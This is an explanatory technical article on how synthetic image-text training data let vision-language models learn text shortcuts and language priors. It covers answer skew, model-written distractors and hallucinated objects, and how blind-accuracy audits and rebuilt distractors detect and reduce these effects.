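# Shortcuts and distribution shift in multimodal models trained on synthetic vision-language data

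## What synthetic vision-language data are, and what counts as a shortcut

Synthetic vision-language data are image-text training data in which a model or program, called the generator, made the text, the image or both. Developers use generators because captions and questions are slow and expensive for people to write, while alt-text, the text that accompanies an image on a web page, is often useless as a description. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the model CLIP, describes a similar problem in a public collection of 100 million photographs. Many of the "titles" were automatic filenames, many of the "descriptions" were camera settings, and only 15 million photographs had usable English text.

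*Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a large fraction of the best open models train on synthetic data, and that the generator's hallucinations and biases can pass into the dataset. The generator's habits of phrasing and of choosing what to mention can also pass into the dataset, and a model may learn those habits instead of learning to use the image.

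### Two kinds of model

An image-text encoder, of which CLIP is the standard example, turns images and texts into lists of numbers and is trained to bring the two lists close together when an image and text match. CLIP's training is contrastive. Each step computes the similarity of all N × N possible pairings in a batch of N image-text pairs, then adjusts the encoder so that the N true pairs score high and the other N² − N score low. CLIP was trained on a collection of 400 million pairs in batches of 32,768, so each step compared the true pairs with more than a billion wrong ones. Its developers first tried predicting captions word by word but found it too slow. The contrastive task is easier because the model only has to tell which whole text belongs to which image. Any feature that separates the right caption from the rest of the batch lowers the loss (the error that training reduces).

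A multimodal language model joins an image encoder to a language model and answers in text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented an early and simple one, LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. It uses a single matrix to convert CLIP's image features into the format that the language model uses for words. Training had two stages. The first updated only the matrix, as the model learned to produce the captions of 595,000 images when asked for a brief description. The second, called instruction tuning, updated both the matrix and the language model. It used 158,000 samples of instruction data, which are questions or requests about images paired with the answers a model should give. The outline of this recipe has changed little, but the datasets have grown. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) draws on about 85 million image-text pairs and two instruction sets of about 22 and 24 million samples.

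In both of LLaVA's stages the loss covers only the answer. The model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the image, the instruction and the answer so far:

p(answer | image, instruction) = product over all answer tokens of p(token | image, instruction, earlier answer tokens)

This formula does not specify which of the three inputs must supply the information. When the question and the opening words of the answer are enough to predict the rest, the model can reduce the loss without using the image.

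### Kinds of synthetic data

Recaptioning, in which a model writes new captions to replace or supplement the alt-text, produces the largest datasets. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024) used one model to recaption all of DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion web images. The model was given the same prompt each time, which asked for a detailed and maximally descriptive caption, and it always chose the most likely next token, up to a limit of 128 tokens. Using one model and one prompt without random sampling makes the captions similar in style, even if each one is accurate. The recaptioning model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also receives the image's original web text, which can supply information that isn't visible in the image, such as a name.

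A language model can rewrite an image's alt-text without using the image itself. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes CapsFusion as merging an image's noisy web text with a synthetic caption of the same image. Developers also use rewriting to repair synthetic captions. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), captions from an in-house model improved video retrieval over users' own text but lowered classification accuracy. The developers suspected repetitive phrasing, measured about 3% repetition, and had a small Llama model reword the captions vividly in under thirty words. A rewriter that receives only text cannot check a caption's claims against the image.

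Language models can also turn captions into questions and answers. The GPT-4 that wrote LLaVA's instruction data accepted only text, so Liu and colleagues gave it captions of each photograph and the coordinates of the objects in it. For a photograph of people packing a car in an underground garage, the captions mentioned luggage and a sport utility vehicle. GPT-4 wrote one question about the type of vehicle and another about the challenge these people face, and answered in the tone of someone looking at the scene. The Douyin SAIL Team worked at a far larger scale for the *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025), using a language model to turn each of about 80 million captions into several question-answer pairs. The team concedes that such text may introduce biases in linguistic expression.

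Captions leave out much of what someone might ask about an image. In *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), people who answered questions about photographs using only a human-written caption got 57.47% right, against 83.30% for people who saw the photograph. The nouns, verbs and adjectives in the captions also differed significantly from those in the questions. A generator that works from captions will tend to produce questions about what the captions mention, so the questions that most need the image are the most likely to be missing.

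Programs can generate questions from templates and take the answers from a simulator or existing annotations. In *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 training questions by the same procedure as VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding that asks for quantities such as object counts and room sizes. These answers are as accurate as the annotations behind them, but the procedure also determines how often each answer occurs. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have an answer of three or less.

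The image itself can be synthetic. For SAIL-VL2's charts, a language model writes plotting code along with a caption and questions, and the code draws the chart. *Genesis* (2026) uses an image generator to expand one seed sample into a family of new scenes that share a chain of reasoning. It argues that caption-based methods stay tied to the images they start from. *VisionFoundry* (2026) uses synthetic images to teach visual perception.

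Developers do filter these data for quality. The SAIL team scored a sample of about 3 million captions for visual richness and agreement with the image, and found 15–20% below its threshold. It then trained smaller models on such scores and used them to cut 300 million captions to 250 million. This filtering targets noise and error, so a set of accurate captions that all open in the same way would pass.

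### Shortcuts, language priors and distribution shift

A shortcut is a cue that lets a model predict the right answer in the training data without learning the ability the data should teach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images of the same kind but fell to random guessing when the objects changed places, because it had learned to use their position. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training data, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The data fit all three rules equally well, so the network could not have learned from them which rule was intended.

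Geirhos and colleagues call the learned rule a "shortcut" and the regularity in the data that permits it a "shortcut opportunity." The second concept is more useful to someone building a dataset, because they can look for such regularities before training a model.

Brown and colleagues count a pattern as a shortcut if it makes the image redundant for a task that is supposed to measure visual understanding, even if the pattern is not an accident. For example, most refrigerators are 150 to 180 centimetres tall, so a model can estimate the height of the one in the picture without measuring anything. That knowledge is true and useful, but the question still fails to test measurement. This definition seems right for training data too, although the source of a regularity matters in practice. Refrigerators will still be that tall after deployment, whereas a regularity that comes from a generator's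 phrasing may disappear as soon as a person writes the question.

Some shortcuts use the image. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) lists nine types, based on the question's wording, the objects in the image, or both. If the question begins "what sport" and the image contains a racket, a model can guess "tennis" from those two cues alone and probably be right. A test that withholds the image would not detect this shortcut.

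The most studied shortcut in this field is the language prior: what a model expects the answer to be from the text alone, before it uses the image. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, write it as P(text) and work out when it does harm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a caption given an image is proportional to P(image | text) × P(text). Suppose that a white duck looks the same in training and in the test, so that the first factor stays put and only the frequency of the texts changes. Dividing out the old prior and multiplying by the new one gives

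P_test(text | image) ∝ P_train(text | image) × P_test(text) / P_train(text)

If the two priors agree, the fraction drops out and the model's own score is already the best one; otherwise, the score favours whatever was common in training. Lin and colleagues give the example of a photograph of people posing in a kitchen, with a wrong caption that says they are cooking. Text about kitchens is more likely to mention cooking, so the prior favours the wrong caption. When the wrong captions are scrambled words, the same prior helps, and a language model can often pick out the true caption without the image. A language prior is therefore not a defect in itself, but it becomes a problem when the text changes between training and testing.

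Such a change is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it meets in use. In vision-language data it helps to keep three shifts apart:

- The images can differ, as when a model trains on rendered charts and then meets photographed ones. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on and poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token on the scan, and to guess from how common pneumonia was there.
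- The style of the text can differ. A model raised on fluent descriptions of a hundred tokens will meet users who type five words.
- The mix of questions can differ, both in what people ask about and in how often each answer is right.

Lin and colleagues' formula covers the text but leaves out the first item on this list, because it assumes that things look the same in training and test. That assumption is doubtful for generated images.

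A model that relies on a shortcut scores well as long as the cue predicts the correct answer, and it fails when distribution shift breaks that link. High accuracy on held-out examples from the same synthetic data is therefore no evidence that the model avoids shortcuts.

### Human-written questions had shortcuts first

Shortcuts were a problem in visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about images, long before synthetic text was common. On DAQUAR, an early dataset, the best text-only model in *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reached 17.15% accuracy, and the best model that used the image reached 19.43%. People guessing without the image scored 7.86%.

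The first VQA dataset was much larger, with 614,163 questions on 204,721 photographs. Agrawal and colleagues told their question writers to stump a smart robot and to ask only questions that required the image. This worked less well than they hoped, since a text-only network still reached 50.39% accuracy, against 57.75% for the same network with image features. People without the image got only 40.81%. The network is unlikely to have more common sense than people, but it had trained on the dataset and learned its patterns, including which answers its writers tended to give and how they worded them.

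Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured those tendencies in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was correct for 39% of those that began "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. This happened because the question writers could see the picture, and people ask whether there is a clock tower when they can see one. A language model that writes questions from a list of the image's contents is in much the same position.

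Their remedy became VQA v2. For each question, workers looked through 24 similar images for one on which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They found none for 22% of the questions, such as "What color is the banana?", so the balance is incomplete. Even so, a text-only model trained on the old data fell from 48.21% on the old test to 41.40% on the balanced one. With balanced training data of the same size as the old set, the baseline network's lead over its text-only counterpart grew modestly, from 6.2 to 7.8 points.

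After balancing, answers still had similar frequencies in training and test, so models could still benefit from memorising which answers were common. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, therefore reshuffled the data into VQA-CP. They grouped questions by opening words and answer, and put each group entirely in either training or test. If "white" is the most common answer to "what color" questions in training, a different answer is most common in the test. The images come from the same pool throughout, so the shift is almost entirely in the mix of questions and answers. MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, dropped from 59.71% on VQA v2 to 36.33% on the reshuffled version.

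That drop probably overstates the reliance on priors, because even a model that looks at the image could score lower when it never saw the test's pairings of question type and answer during training. Si and colleagues object that VQA-CP tests only the shortcut from question type to answer. They also object that its answer frequencies in the test set are almost the reverse of those in training, so a method can score well by avoiding answers that were common in training. One such method improved results on only a few of their nine shifted tests.

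People wrote all of these questions, so shortcuts are not unique to machine-generated text. Synthetic data may concentrate them more, because thousands of workers have different habits, while a single model repeats the same patterns across millions of examples.

### In the training data, in the test, or in both

Brown and colleagues distinguish a training failure, in which biased data keep a model from learning robust features, from an evaluation failure, in which artifacts in the test allow a high score regardless of training. VQA-CP exposes training failures because the cue in the training data is missing from the test, so the score of a model that relies on it collapses. Scrambled captions are an example of an evaluation failure. A text-only model can do well on them, so a good result is little evidence of visual understanding, even for a model with sound training data.

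A shortcut is worse when the training data and the benchmark share it, because learning it raises the score. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on their 10,000 template questions, which were generated by the same procedure as VSI-Bench and so have similarly skewed answers. The model's accuracy on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who saw only the first figure would have concluded that the questions teach spatial understanding.

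## How a generator's habits become shortcuts

A video model that gains 18.8 points without seeing any video has learned to answer from the text of the questions. Whether training encourages this shortcut depends on how much the image can lower the loss beyond what the text alone does. A developer can estimate that further reduction for a given dataset.

### How much the image can lower the loss

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. For an answer whose possible values have probabilities p, it is

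H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a model sees only the text, its average loss cannot fall below H(answer | text), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the text. With the image as well, the floor is H(answer | text, image). The difference,

H(answer | text) − H(answer | text, image)

is the most that using the image can take off the best possible loss. Nothing else in training favours using the image.

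Take a multiple-choice question with four equally likely options. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and an image that settles the question saves all of it. Now suppose that something in the wording points to the right option 90% of the time, and that the other three options share the remaining 10% evenly. The text alone then leaves

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ (0.1/3) ≈ 0.14 + 0.49 = 0.63 bits

so the image can save at most 0.63 bits instead of 2. If the cue works 99% of the time, the image can save only about 0.1.

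A model whose confidence in the cue matches the cue's accuracy has a loss of 0.15 bits when the cue is right and 4.9 bits when it is wrong. The cue is wrong on only a tenth of the questions, but those questions contribute 78% of the average loss of 0.63 bits. A cleaning step that removes examples with unusually high loss could therefore remove most of the examples that still train the model to use the image.

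These figures are limits for a fully trained model. They don't determine whether it learns the text cue or the image first when either would be enough. A multimodal language model usually starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, so the wording is probably easier to exploit than the image.

The same comparison applies to every token in a long answer. In the data that Liu and colleagues made for LLaVA, GPT-4's answer about the car in the garage begins "The image features a black sport utility vehicle". Once a model has picked up GPT-4's style, it can predict "The image features" with almost no loss, and it can predict "utility vehicle" from "sport". It needs the picture only for "black" and "sport". The loss includes all of these tokens, so filler adds training text without making the image more useful.

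### Contrastive training needs very few bits

An image-text encoder also faces a multiple-choice question, with the captions in the batch as its options. For image i, the usual contrastive loss, called InfoNCE, is

loss = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. Since 4,096 is 2¹², 12 bits are enough to pick the right caption out of a batch of 4,096 pairs. CLIP's batches of 32,768 take 15. A detailed caption can hold far more information than that, but once an encoder has 12 reliable bits, the rest of the caption can do little to lower the loss. Larger batches help slowly, because each doubling demands only one more bit.

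Those bits can come from any cue that the image encoder can recover from the picture.

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, deliberately built such a cue. They used two photo collections with five captions per image, Flickr30k (31,000 images) and MS-COCO (123,287). They gave each image a six-digit code, overlaid it along the top as handwritten digits, and added the same digits to the end of each caption. They then fine-tuned CLIP on these data for five epochs and trained a smaller encoder, VSE++, from scratch for thirty.

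Their score adds up six percentages: how often the right match is among the top one, five and ten results, searching from image to text and from text to image. The maximum is 600. When the test pairs also carried codes, both encoders scored perfectly. Without codes in the test, the scores were:

| Training | CLIP, Flickr30k | CLIP, MS-COCO | VSE++, Flickr30k | VSE++, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
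| No codes | 543.5 | 447.5 | 409.0 | 363.8 |
| Codes | 436.2 | 149.4 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Codes, with latent target decoding | 463.6 | 223.4 | 274.6 | 71.3 |
| Codes, with implicit feature modification | 495.2 | 235.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

VSE++ learned the codes and almost nothing else. CLIP scored lower than it had before fine-tuning, so training on the codes made it lose existing abilities.

Two controls make the explanation convincing. Adding codes to only the images or only the captions, where they can't help with matching, left CLIP's score unchanged and lowered VSE++'s slightly at most, so the damage didn't come from the digits covering part of the picture. Bleeker and colleagues also varied the number of different codes. The more bits the codes carried, the worse both encoders did without them, while a constant code, which carries no bits, made no difference to CLIP.

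The two remedies in the table work differently. Latent target decoding adds a second loss, under which a decoder must recover the caption's meaning from the encoder's representation of it, so the encoder can't discard everything except the code. Implicit feature modification lowers the score of each true pair during training and raises the scores of the wrong ones, so that the features the encoder already relies on no longer suffice. Both helped CLIP, but only the first helped VSE++, and neither came close to undoing the damage on MS-COCO. (The baseline runs for the second remedy scored within about ten points of those in the table.)

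Bleeker and colleagues also give a proof that contrastive training loses information when an image has several captions. If one caption includes "a red car" and another adds that the car is "on a street", an image representation fitted to the first caption omits the street. The proof assumes that the encoder keeps only the information needed to match the current caption. The loss doesn't explicitly require this, so the experiment is better evidence.

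The codes were perfectly reliable, easy to read and unrelated to the content of the picture, whereas a generator's habits are noisier. The experiment shows that contrastive training will lead a model to rely on an easier cue at the expense of the caption's meaning. It doesn't measure how strong any natural cue is, and it covers only two models and one loss.

### Where the cues come from

A generator's habits can act as shortcuts, just as the injected digit codes can. Researchers have tested three of these habits by changing the data and retraining a model: templates that skew the answers, model-written distractors (the wrong options in a multiple-choice question), and captions that mention objects that aren't in the image. The work with injected codes supports the concern about captions that repeat one layout, but real training images don't have such codes printed on them. For questions written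 from captions, and for captions that leave out names, the evidence depends more on comparisons of existing models and on what information the generator is given.

### Questions written from captions

LLaVA's instruction data, which GPT-4 wrote without seeing the images, are the standard example. GPT-4 received each photograph's five MS-COCO captions and object positions, along with a few handmade examples, which were the only new human annotation. It produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 samples that require reasoning.

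The prompt called for questions with definite answers and allowed questions about things clearly absent from the image. Captions are a poor basis for questions about absent things, because an object that no caption mentions may still be in the image. In the handmade example about a fire hydrant in the snow, all four questions concern things the captions mention or imply. The example about a skier does include a question with the answer "no", about whether anyone else is visible, but one of the captions specifies "a single person". GPT-4 will therefore tend to ask about things that are present, and a model trained on its questions can learn to assume that whatever a question mentions is in the image.

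The questions also describe the scene. One asks whether the hydrant is fully covered by snow or partially visible, which reveals that there is a hydrant and snow. LLaVA's training keeps the earlier questions and answers in the text, so H(answer | text) is likely to fall as the conversation goes on, and the model may hardly need the image to predict the last answers.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models tend to answer "yes" when asked if an object is in an image, even when it is absent. In their method, POPE, "yes" is the right answer to exactly half the questions. On 500 MS-COCO images with six questions each, LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time when the absent objects were chosen at random and 99% when they were objects that often appear with those in the image. Its accuracy was 54.4% and 50.8% respectively,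 while random guessing would get 50%. InstructBLIP, whose instruction data came from a wide range of public datasets, reached 88.7% and 74.4%.

These models differ in more than their data, and MiniGPT-4 doesn't fit the idea that machine-written text is to blame. It was trained on about 3,500 descriptions that ChatGPT had polished, yet it answered "yes" to only 55% of the random questions and got 77.8% right. This may be because its data contained descriptions rather than questions about objects, so it had less opportunity to learn to answer "yes" to such questions. That explanation is a guess until someone trains the same model on both kinds of data.

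A generator that receives the image itself avoids part of the problem. *To See is to Believe* (2023) prompts GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to write questions that a person with only a text description could not answer accurately. This should produce questions about details that captions miss. But the generator may still write questions mostly about things that are in the image, as the human writers of the first VQA dataset did.

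### Distractors written to fit the answer

Developers often start with the right answer and ask a model to write the wrong ones, called distractors. *SIEVES* (2026) does this to turn an existing set of visual questions into multiple-choice form. The generator receives the question, the right answer and a crop of the relevant part of the image, and returns plausible distractors. Because the right answer and the distractors come from different sources, their styles can differ. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that several language models wrote distractors similar to one another's but generally unlike those people had written for the same questions. The questions were text-only, but the same probably applies to visual questions.

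Having one model write all the options removes the difference in authorship, but the distractors may still be built around the right answer. Suppose the options are "a red car on a bridge", "a blue car on a bridge", "a red car in a tunnel" and "a red truck on a bridge". Three of the four are red, three are cars and three are on a bridge, so the first option is the obvious guess even without the picture. Where possible, *SIEVES* also gives its generator a wrong answer that another model produced, which is less likely to be a small edit of the right one. An experiment with questions about driving has tested this shortcut directly.

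Contrastive training has the same problem when it uses hard negatives, which are wrong captions that differ from the right one in a small detail. Li and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data*, point out that rules for swapping words often produce nonsense or bad grammar, and an encoder can reject such captions on those grounds alone. They have one language model write both a wrong version and a correct rewording of each caption, so that any traces of the generator appear in both. This reduces differences in style more than differences in plausibility. In one of their examples, the wrong caption turns people on a bus into animals, which a model can reject using only a language prior.

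### Templates that skew the answers

A program that fills in templates has no distinctive writing style, but it can still make some answers much more common than others. If 87% of the answers to a yes/no template are "yes", the question's text leaves 0.56 bits of uncertainty about the answer, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common.

The best evidence for this route is a fine-tuning experiment by Brown and colleagues. Fine-tuning on template questions raised a model's score almost as much without the video as with it. The test questions had the same skew as the training questions, so the experiment shows that the model learned the answer frequencies, but not how much more it would have learned about space from balanced questions.

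### Captions that repeat one layout

A captioner that works from one prompt tends to give every caption the same structure. In contrastive training, a phrase that appears in every caption is harmless in itself because, like the constant code, it can't distinguish one caption from another. The risk is that the shared structure concentrates the distinguishing information in one place. If each caption opens with a summary of the scene, that summary may supply the dozen or so bits needed to pick out the right caption in a batch, and the encoder then gains little from reading the details that follow.

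A fixed caption layout makes more tokens predictable for a multimodal language model. If the captioner always describes the main subject, then the background, then the mood, the model can learn the transitions without using the picture.

### Objects that the generator expects to find

In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) checked LLaVA's instruction data with an object detector and an image-text matching model. They found that 28.1% of sentences named an object that wasn't in the image, 36.0% contained a wrong relation between objects, and 33.7% contained a wrong attribute, such as colour or size. The checking models also make mistakes, so these rates are rough.

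A generator's errors follow a pattern, whereas random errors would only add noise. If a generator mentions chairs in every caption about a dining table, a model can predict "chair" from "dining table" whether or not the picture shows any chairs. The image can't lower the loss on that word, and a model that relies on the image will have a higher loss than one that relies on the text.

Trained models make errors that fit this account. In the four models that Li and colleagues examined, 42% to 55% of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent in MS-COCO. If invented objects were spread evenly over the dataset's 80 object types, about 12.5% would be in the top ten. *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025) reports two sets of results, in which 20% and 16% of invented objects were the ones that appeared most often in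 the training data alongside something the model had already mentioned in the same description.

Actions follow the same pattern. In *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), LLaVA wrongly agreed that a soccer player was kicking a ball, but answered correctly when asked about a cat kicking one.

Objects that are common in MS-COCO are also common in the world and in the text the language model was pretrained on, so these correlations can't show that the instruction data caused the errors. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) comes closer to showing this by comparing two models with similar components but different training data. MiniGPT-4 most often hallucinated clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl hallucinated people and cars.

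Longer descriptions seem to have a higher rate of hallucinated objects. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the average length rose from 64 to 91, and the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) lists three main factors in object hallucination: co-occurrence, the model's uncertainty, and position in the text.

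Yu and colleagues split each of LLaVA's descriptions into small claims, had ChatGPT turn each claim into a question, and put the questions to three models that could see the image. If the models' answers agreed too little with a claim, ChatGPT removed it. The share of sentences that mentioned an object absent from the image fell from 28.1% to 8.3%. They then added altered images that place objects in scenes where they rarely occur. Training on the cleaned data reduced hallucination, and the full method cut it by 44.6% in relative terms, while overall performance remained competitive with LLaVA's.

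This is good evidence that errors in the data reach the trained model, but weaker evidence about co-occurrence in particular, because the cleaning removed false claims of every kind. The three checking models may also share the generator's biases. If they all associate chairs with tables, a false mention of a chair beside a table could pass the check.

### Names and rare facts that captions leave out

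A captioner that receives only the picture can't name a village unless it recognises the place, but the photographer may have typed the name into the alt-text. The missing name is a gap in the data rather than a shortcut, because it gives a model trained on the captions no cue to exploit. If every caption of a building reads "a tall stone tower", learning which tower it is doesn't help the model in training.

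Selection can have a similar effect on original captions. When Liu and colleagues chose the image-text pairs for LLaVA's first training stage, they ignored noun phrases that appeared fewer than three times in the source collection, so a caption with a rare phrase could be included only if it also contained a more common one.

LLaVA could name Elon Musk in a photograph, although he appears in neither of its training sets. Liu and colleagues suggest that the web images used to train CLIP, its vision encoder, may have included pictures of him. Knowledge of names can thus come from an encoder pretrained on original web text. An encoder trained from scratch on synthetic captions lacks that source, and how much world knowledge it loses will depend on how much alt-text stays in the training mixture.

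## Checking question-and-answer data with the images withheld

The simplest way to find text shortcuts in question-and-answer data is to withhold the images and see how many questions a model still gets right. That share is the blind accuracy, and it needs a baseline to compare with, such as the 25% that guessing scores on four options. One blind run with a ready-made model often finds little, because the model hasn't learned the dataset's habits. A fuller check has six steps:

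1. Count how often each answer is right, and in which position, for every type of question.
2. Run several ready-made models on the text alone, including the generator.
3. Fine-tune a small model on part of the data and test it blind on the rest.
4. Score each item by how well the text predicts its answer.
5. Find the cue behind the high scores.
6. Repair or remove the affected items, then start again, since a repair can introduce a new cue.

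The first two steps are cheap, but a dataset can pass both and still be almost entirely answerable without images.

### Answer frequencies and positions

The first baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer. In DriveLM, a dataset of questions about driving scenes, 78.6% of the answers about how the car itself will move are "going ahead". Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) noticed this imbalance and re-sampled the questions when they built the DriveBench test from DriveLM (*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*).

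Answer frequencies can look balanced overall but be skewed for a particular object. CV-Bench tests basic visual skills such as counting and judging depth. Brown and colleagues found that "keyboard" and "clothes" were the right answer every time they came up in its depth questions. VSI-Bench, the test of spatial understanding, asks in what order objects appear in a video, and a clock came fourth in all 50 correct answers that included one. A developer has to count answers separately for each template and each object to catch such patterns.

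Correct answers can also repeat a sentence structure. In *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) audited four tests that ask about videos of traffic accidents. In one of them, MM-AU, 234 correct answers shared the same structure. On one question, a very similar sentence was a wrong option, and every model they ran without the video chose it.

### A driving dataset that passed the cheap checks

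Zoox, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, wanted to train a small model to recognise what a road user is doing in a ten-second clip of traffic seen from above. In *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) turned 59,940 such clips into four-option questions and held out 1,796 of them for testing. Hand-written rules had labelled each clip with one of twelve manoeuvres, such as a lane change or a U-turn, and each manoeuvre had nearly the same number of clips. An automatic check changed the label to "agent not visible" in the 18.8% of clips where the road user was out of view.

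Gemini 2.5 then phrased each label as a question and a true answer, under instructions to add nothing that the label didn't contain. Next, it used the question, the clip and the true answer to write three plausible distractors.

The correct answers were spread evenly over the four positions, and a manual check of random questions found no obvious giveaways, such as distractors of an unusual length. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 38.1% right, 13.1 points above chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 32.7% and Qwen2-VL-7B got 29.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably scored highest because it generated the questions, which follow its own patterns of phrasing.

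Kulgod and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on the questions and clips and tested it with the video blanked out. On questions that didn't offer "agent not visible" as an option, it scored 91.9%, or 66.9 points above chance. With the video, it scored 93.8% on the whole test set. Human experts who watched the clips averaged 88.7% on a sample of 360 questions, so the model did about as well without the video as people did with it, although on a different selection of questions.

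Questions that offer "agent not visible" should be analysed separately, because that option is a reasonable response to a blank video. The fine-tuned model chose it 99.7% of the time when it was correct. When it was wrong, the model still picked the true manoeuvre 64.7% of the time, so the wording of the options often influenced its answer more than the blank video did.

Kulgod and colleagues didn't identify the exact cue, but their fix doesn't depend on knowing it. They kept each question and its true answer but replaced the distractors. To do this, they picked three other manoeuvres from the list of labels and, for each one, took a true answer from another clip, changing only the name of the road user. Every option is now a sentence that Gemini wrote as a true answer, so the way it was written doesn't reveal whether it is correct.

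The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B in per cent. "All orders" counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in each of four orderings of the options. The blind column covers questions without the "agent not visible" option. The image encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model stayed frozen except in the rows marked "whole model".

| Distractors | Training | With video | All orders | Blind |
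|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Gemini | None | 29.2 | 6.5 | 23.4 |
| Written by Gemini | Ordinary | 93.8 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| From other clips | None | 24.4 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| From other clips | Ordinary | 75.7 | 66.4 | 27.9 |
| From other clips | Option dropping | 77.3 | 70.8 | 30.4 |
| From other clips | Ordinary, whole model | 88.1 | 84.4 | 29.5 |
| From other clips | Option dropping, whole model | 92.1 | 87.6 | 29.9 |

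The repair cut accuracy without the video from 91.9% to 27.9%, which is 2.9 points above chance. Accuracy with the video also fell, from 93.8% to 75.7%, but each model was tested on the kind of question it had trained on, and the original questions can be answered without the video. The model trained on the original questions was never tested on the repaired ones, a test that would have shown how much it had learned about manoeuvres.

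Training the image encoder as well recovered most of the lost accuracy. The encoder had probably seen few videos filmed from above. With the original distractors, the score was already 93.8%, so a developer would have had little reason to train the encoder.

### Dropping the options early in training

Kulgod and colleagues also tried removing the answer options from some of the training questions, so that the model had to write the answer itself. It then can't compare the options with one another, and the video becomes its main source of information. They removed options from most questions early in training and gradually brought them back. A schedule that fits this description is

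x(t) = max(d_min, d_max − (d_max − d_min)(t/τ)²)

where x(t) is the percentage of questions without options at step t, d_max and d_min are the highest and lowest percentages, and τ is the length of the schedule in steps. They set d_max to 100, d_min to 0 and τ to 670, in runs of at most 2,500 steps. Under this formula, 75% of questions would have no options at step 335, and all of them would have options from step 670. The published formula multiplies the squared term by d_min alone. With d_min at zero it would stay at 100% throughout, so this is presumably a misprint.

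With the image encoder frozen, the schedule made the model less sensitive to the order of the options. The gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy in all orders shrank from 9.3 to 6.5 points. When training updated the whole model, the gap grew slightly, from 3.7 to 4.5 points, although both scores improved.

Accuracy without the video was 5.4 points above chance with the schedule and 2.9 points above chance without it. Kulgod and colleagues interpret their results as better use of the video, but this increase is weak evidence against that. It could be random variation, since its standard error would be about 1.5 points even if all 1,796 test questions counted towards it. The gain in accuracy with the video, which was 4.0 points when the whole model was trained, is a better argument for the schedule.

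The study covers one small model and one task. Kulgod and colleagues note that Gemini's training data may have included little traffic seen from above, which could have made its distractors more formulaic than usual. The repair also relies on a fixed list of labels, which guarantees that an answer borrowed from another image is false. With open questions about photographs, a borrowed answer might be true, or might be so unrelated to the question that a model could rule it out from the text alone.

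The blind scores might also miss any weak text cues left in the repaired questions. This model had the video during training and lost it only in the test, so its blind accuracy measures the text cues it came to rely on. It might have ignored weaker cues because it had learned to use the video. Training a model on the text alone is a more direct test of how well the text predicts the answers.

### Scoring each question by training on text alone

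Brown and colleagues developed the Test-set Stress-Test to audit benchmarks. It splits the test set into several parts, usually five. A language model trains on the questions, options and answers in four of the parts, without any images, and then answers the questions in the fifth. The process repeats with a fresh model for each held-out part, so every question is answered by a model that didn't train on it.

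The method produces an overall blind accuracy, which can be compared with the same model's blind accuracy before training, and a bias score s(x) for each question. The score is the model's confidence in the true answer when question x was in the held-out part. A high s(x) means that the text of the other questions was enough to predict this answer.

Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A full run took about 20 minutes on four A100 GPUs. Each Zoox run used video and far more questions, and took 20 hours on eight B200s.

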